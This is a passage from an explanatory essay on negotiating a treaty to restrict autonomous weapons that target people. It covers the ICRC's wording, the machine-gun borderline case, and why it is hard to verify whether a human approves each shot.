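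The ICRC's wording also leaves unclear whether autonomous vehicles would be allowed to attack machine guns. A machine gun is military by nature, and engineers could program a vehicle to recognize its shape or muzzle flash instead of recognizing people, but the attack would still kill the person firing it. The ICRC could reply that the profile "otherwise represents" a person, since somebody normally has to fire the gun. But somebody normally has to drive a tank too, and the ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack tanks. Negotiators would need to decide whether a target like this counts as a crewed object or an armed person, and infantry combat would give them many borderline cases.

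### Could anyone check?

A vehicle that waits for approval and one that chooses its own targets can have the same hull, cameras, gun and recognition software. The difference may be a single setting that controls whether the vehicle waits for a signal before firing. A state could show inspectors the first version and load the second later the same day.

The capability test makes this harder. If "capable" refers only to the software now on the vehicle, an update can turn a supervised vehicle into an autonomous weapon. If it also covers what an easy update could add, it might include almost every remotely operated gun with target recognition, which states would not accept. The description, as In den Bosch explained it, does not specify how much modification counts.

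The December draft partly addressed this by asking states to review changes that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects or attacks targets. Ireland regretted that the September report omitted reviews after modification, while the United States said the group needed more time to decide when and how to do them. France's delegate listed "verification measures" among the report's contents, but the checks in the December draft were legal reviews and tests that each state would carry out on its own weapons. Türkiye insisted that nothing in the report requires a state to share source code or training data.

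Looking for software that recognizes people would not help much either, because a vehicle needs it to attack soldiers, to show them to an operator, and to avoid running over civilians. A treaty that discouraged such software could make lawful vehicles more dangerous.

Other evidence would be harder to fake. An army could build the firing circuit so that the gun physically cannot shoot without a signal from a person's controller, and inspectors could examine the circuit. The army would have to accept that a jammed vehicle could not fire at all. Inspectors could also count operator stations. A brigade with 300 armed vehicles and 20 stations would give each operator 15 vehicles, but in the illustrative queue one operator could not keep up with six. That ratio would justify asking how the brigade meant to approve its shots, though it would not prove a violation, because the vehicles might never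 all fight at once.

Combat would provide some evidence of whether a person was approving each shot. If vehicles kept finding and shooting new targets after an opponent had cut every link to them, nobody could be approving the shots. However, the opponent would have to be sure that no cable or hidden relay remained, and would have reasons to exaggerate. Secure records of each approval could help settle the dispute, but the army that owned the vehicles would probably hold those records.

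A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and states adopted it anyway. But laser blinding is an unusual injury that points to the weapon, whereas a bullet wound looks the same whether or not an operator approved the shot.
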